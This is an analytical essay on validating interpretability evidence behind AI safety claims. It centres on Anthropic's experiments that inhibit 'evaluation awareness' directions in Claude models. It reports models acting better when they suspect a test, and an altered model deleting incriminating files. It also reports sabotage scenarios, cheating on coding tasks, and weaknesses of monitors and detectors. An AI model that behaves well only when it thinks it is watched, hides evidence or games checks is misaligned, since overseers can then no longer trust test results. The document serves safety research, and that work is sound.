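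Štefánik and colleagues object that highly controlled benchmarks reveal little about the most capable models. Their olympiad competition tests interpretability tools on failures that nobody planted but that the organisers can check. Developers also use these tools on questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested and didn't say so.

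## Checking an attribution that a safety decision rests on

Developers of language models have begun to cite evidence from a model's internals when they argue that the model is safe to release. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the company's tests of the new model, contains a detailed example. Anthropic concluded, partly from experiments on internal features, that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than earlier Claude models. Each of the checks that genomicists and interpretability researchers use can be applied to these experiments.

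### Suppressing the signs of a test

Many of Anthropic's alignment tests put a model in an invented situation where it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic had observed that models rarely misbehave after writing this, so the results might overstate how well Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use. Anthropic uses the term "evaluation awareness" for the extent to which a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test wouldn't solve the problem if the model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

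The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity rose most on the misalignment tests. On one set of tests, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise.

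They then collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, one calling a scenario fictional and the other calling it real, for example, and each direction was the difference between the two activations at the last token. To inhibit a direction $v$, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the activation $h_t$ at every token $t$:

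$$h_t'=h_t-c\,v .$$

If $c$ is too small, the inhibition has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers chose $c$ by trial. The table shows how often the model took a misaligned action with and without the inhibition. The last column gives the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, without inhibition.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misaligned | Misaligned, strongest inhibition | Sonnet 4 |
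|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypots" that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, most of the 14 directions produced misaligned behaviour at rates between 0% and 5%. Pushing the model along ten random SAE features produced no misaligned behaviour. An AI auditor also held longer conversations with the model, based on 50 prompts. Inhibiting some directions made the model follow harmful instructions more often, but its behaviour was never more concerning than that of Sonnet 4 or the larger Opus 4.1.

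Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on these tests but not all of it.

### Seven checks on one claim

The honeypots resemble scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the 0% may partly reflect that training, much as near-copies of training regions in a test set inflate a genomic model's score. The number of prompts is also small, and zero misaligned actions in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is weaker still. If the rates are 9% and 11%, the 95% interval for the difference runs roughly from 6 points in Sonnet 4's favour to 10 points in Sonnet 4.5's. The research scenarios give much better evidence of improvement, because the gap in them is about 40 points.

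The ten random features are a useful null because they count against the simplest objection, that any strong push makes the model misbehave. But with only ten nulls, the formula for comparing a network with random ones can't give a direction a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, and Anthropic tried 14 directions. The size of the effect partly makes up for this, since the random features produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, if each ran on all 100 prompts. A bigger problem is that the random features matched only the SAE directions in length. The four directions from prompt pairs had their own lengths, so they have no matching null.

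All 14 directions reduced the model's mentions of a test, but they disagreed about misaligned actions, which matter more for safety. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers found some of the SAE features by searching for ones that pointed the same way as the prompt-pair directions. A method that uses no directions at all supported part of the account. It exaggerates the difference between two models by sampling from the logits

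$$z_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha=1$ and Sonnet 4 as the old model, the exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 described scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier in its answers. This is evidence that the awareness had grown, but it doesn't show whether the awareness kept the model from misbehaving.

The researchers also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed most in training, and they warn that this doesn't rule out deception. In the models that Paulo and Belrose studied, most SAE features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained with a different random seed, so searching several SAEs would have been more informative.

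The direction used for the intervention may represent more than the idea of a test. The feature "fake or suspicious content" also promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious", and some of the honeypots involve falsified records and hidden payments. Inhibiting this feature might make the model worse at noticing fraud, whether or not it treats the scenario as a test. Anthropic's researchers consider a similar explanation, that the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethics. They think this is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the text that activates the features refers to good or bad conduct, but they can't rule it out.

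In the card for a later model, Anthropic suggested that the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also ask this in real use. The commentator thezvi quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* and says the idea shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to copy ChromBPNet's negative control, which tried the GATA1 motif in a model of cells that make no GATA proteins. Researchers could inhibit the same directions in conversations that the model already treats as real. If misconduct rose there too, the directions would have to represent something besides tests.

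Inhibiting a direction intervenes on the real model, whereas an attribution graph describes a replacement, but it is less clear whether the altered state is informative. In one honeypot, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files. With a direction inhibited, it deleted them without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves without steering. The researchers suggest either that the model took whatever action the scenario offered without weighing the ethics, or that the inhibition had damaged its reasoning. They had also tuned the strength to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, which suits a search for the worst case but weakens the result as evidence for a mechanism. The card reports no runs that added the directions instead of subtracting them.

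The analysis closest to a forecast used 1,000 responses from the early version, ten for each honeypot, because the final version produced too few responses that did not mention a test. Among the early version's responses that did not mention one, the activity of four features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. The features came from a search on similar scenarios, so no kind of scenario was held out.

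A stronger forecast would concern behaviour in real use, which OpenAI has found can differ from behaviour in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly matching cases from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour. What the models thought the test measured mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Suppressing a model's general idea of "test" could therefore improve or worsen its behaviour.

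Anthropic reports no known-answer test of its inhibition method, but other researchers ran one soon afterwards. Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda trained an open model to write code differently when the prompt contained signs of an evaluation, then inhibited a direction taken from the model before that training. The model returned to its deployment behaviour even though the signs were still in the prompt. This is good evidence that the method can work. But the trained habit was a harmless detail of programming style, and nobody deliberately trained Sonnet 4.5 to react to tests as it did.

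| Check | What Anthropic did | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the claim | Three sets of invented scenarios and 50 longer audits | Inhibition raised misconduct in two of the three sets and in the audits | Realistic scenarios unlike those used in training |
| Null | Ten random SAE features | No misaligned actions on the honeypots | More random directions, including some matched to the prompt pairs |
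| Agreement of methods | SAE features, prompt pairs and exaggerated differences between models | Agreement that awareness grew, disagreement about its effect on conduct | Directions found independently, and a second SAE |
| Bias of the instrument | Inspected what the directions respond to and dropped garbled transcripts | Mixing with ethics unlikely but possible | The same inhibition in conversations that are not tests |
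| Interventions | Subtracted each direction at every token | Misaligned actions in up to 8–9% of honeypots | Adding the directions, and a strength fixed in advance |
| Held-out forecasts | Predicted misaligned responses from feature activity | Slightly better than chance | Predictions for new scenarios and for real use |
| Known answers | None | – | A planted reaction to tests, preferably a harmful one |

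The experiments provide good evidence that some directions linked to fiction and testing affect how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in honeypots. They provide weaker evidence that these directions represent evaluation awareness. Any conclusion about how the model behaves in real use is still an extrapolation, and Anthropic agrees that even a perfect understanding of contrived tests probably wouldn't settle that question.

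### What later cards added

Anthropic continued this work with inhibition experiments in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, according to the passage thezvi quotes, inhibition modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, again with only modest effects on behaviour.

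The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), uses a different measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

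The 43% also needs a null, which the same pipeline could provide by scoring transcripts of ordinary use, where a high score would usually be a mistake. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the 43% comes from the investigator and the judge, which are often AI models too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues, about an earlier card, that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. One tool that Anthropic built for Claude Mythos Preview turns activations into sentences, and *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of that model's card, notes that the tool may make things up. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the tool mentions it consistently, but consistent mentions could equally come from a consistent bias in the tool.

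Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but says real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being tested. Interpretability is only part of the evidence, which also includes monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. That autumn, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of real incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

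### A model can change between checks

Scanning DNA for CTCF motifs doesn't change the DNA, but developers keep training their language models and use test results to decide how. Training may change what a check measures without changing the behaviour the check was supposed to track. This can happen unintentionally, for instance if developers repeatedly choose the version that looks best on the check. The nearest case in genomics is the laboratory that retrained its ChromBPNet models until they passed a test for Tn5 bias, which made a pass weaker evidence that the models were free of that bias.

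During Sonnet 4.5's training, the features linked to fake content grew more active on the honeypots between the early and final versions. The same inhibitions had larger effects on the early version, sometimes pushing its misconduct above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic checked that its SAE still reconstructed the activations of other versions well, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still plays the same role. Tests can also become outdated. Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models recognises tests more easily, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one may be obviously artificial to the next.

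A safety check on a language model needs validating again for every new version, whereas a catalogue of motifs stays useful for decades. The check remains more useful if developers don't use it in training or to choose between versions.

### One real case in 10,000

The misconduct that developers most want to catch is also rare, so they have few real examples to test a detector on. Zhou and colleagues had 42,736 sequences with a known CTCF binding site, and even SP1 had 1,808. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on its honeypots until researchers altered it. If a detector finds 19 of 20 confirmed cases, its estimated detection rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

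False alarms are a larger problem. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On the model Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. It reads the conversation and not the model's internals, but the arithmetic is the same for a detector built on SAE features. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is truly harmful and that the detector catches 94% of those. In a million conversations:

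| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 989,901 |

Only 94 of the 10,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 107. Catching every real case would raise this only to 100 of 10,099, or about 1 in 101. Average accuracy is misleading here, since the detector is right 99.0% of the time but one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. AUROC does not reflect the problem either, because it does not depend on how rare the positives are.

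For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0094%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is that good would take roughly 32,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. An easier option is to run a second detector on the flagged conversations. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 88 real cases and 100 false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two detectors from the same model family, or two that read the same SAE, probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

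Genomicists also deal with rare positives, since a short motif matches many places in a genome where no protein binds. But they can usually tolerate the laboratory time that false positives waste, and a missed site seldom does damage. With a safety detector, reviewers have to read thousands of false alarms to find the real cases, and one of the six missed cases could be the one that mattered.

### How much proof is enough

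Researchers disagree about how much of this checking an explanation needs before anyone relies on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first declare which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then test the explanation against nulls and report its uncertainty and remaining error. For Sonnet 4.5, the question might be how often the model would misbehave if it did not represent a scenario as a test, and the candidate explanations would be the 14 directions. Zhou and colleagues want a similar process for genomics, modeled on clinical trials and including the duty to report adverse events.

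In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it cut back its work on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, argues that researchers should choose a concrete task with a measurable result, start with the simplest method, and use a more elaborate one only if it does better. It gives the Sonnet 4.5 experiments as an example of useful work. Those experiments showed that some of the model's good behaviour depended on signs of a test, and they did so without a full understanding of the model.

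*Dead Salmons* also values explanations for the prediction and control they allow, and both positions call for comparisons with something simple. For evaluation awareness, one simple comparison is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to a programming task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. This measures an effect of test awareness without access to the model's internals. But it can only add a sign of testing, whereas inhibition might remove one that the model has already detected.

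The right standard depends on how a developer uses the result. If inhibiting a direction makes a model delete incriminating files, the finding is worth investigating even if the direction is mislabeled, and a false alarm wastes only some time, so it is enough for the attribution to be useful. The stricter standard should apply when a developer treats a low rate of misconduct as reassurance, because the rate may only be low because the researchers inhibited the wrong directions. Anthropic used the Sonnet 4.5 experiments in both ways. It treated the 8–9% rate as a warning about its tests, but it also offered reassurance that the rate did not exceed Sonnet 4's 11%, with only ten random directions as a null and no forecast of real use.

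Fixing the threshold in advance would also help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but describes Anthropic's marginal risk judgements as "vibes", in which the company gathers data and then decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Before running inhibition experiments, a developer could state what rate of misaligned actions, across how many directions, would delay a release.
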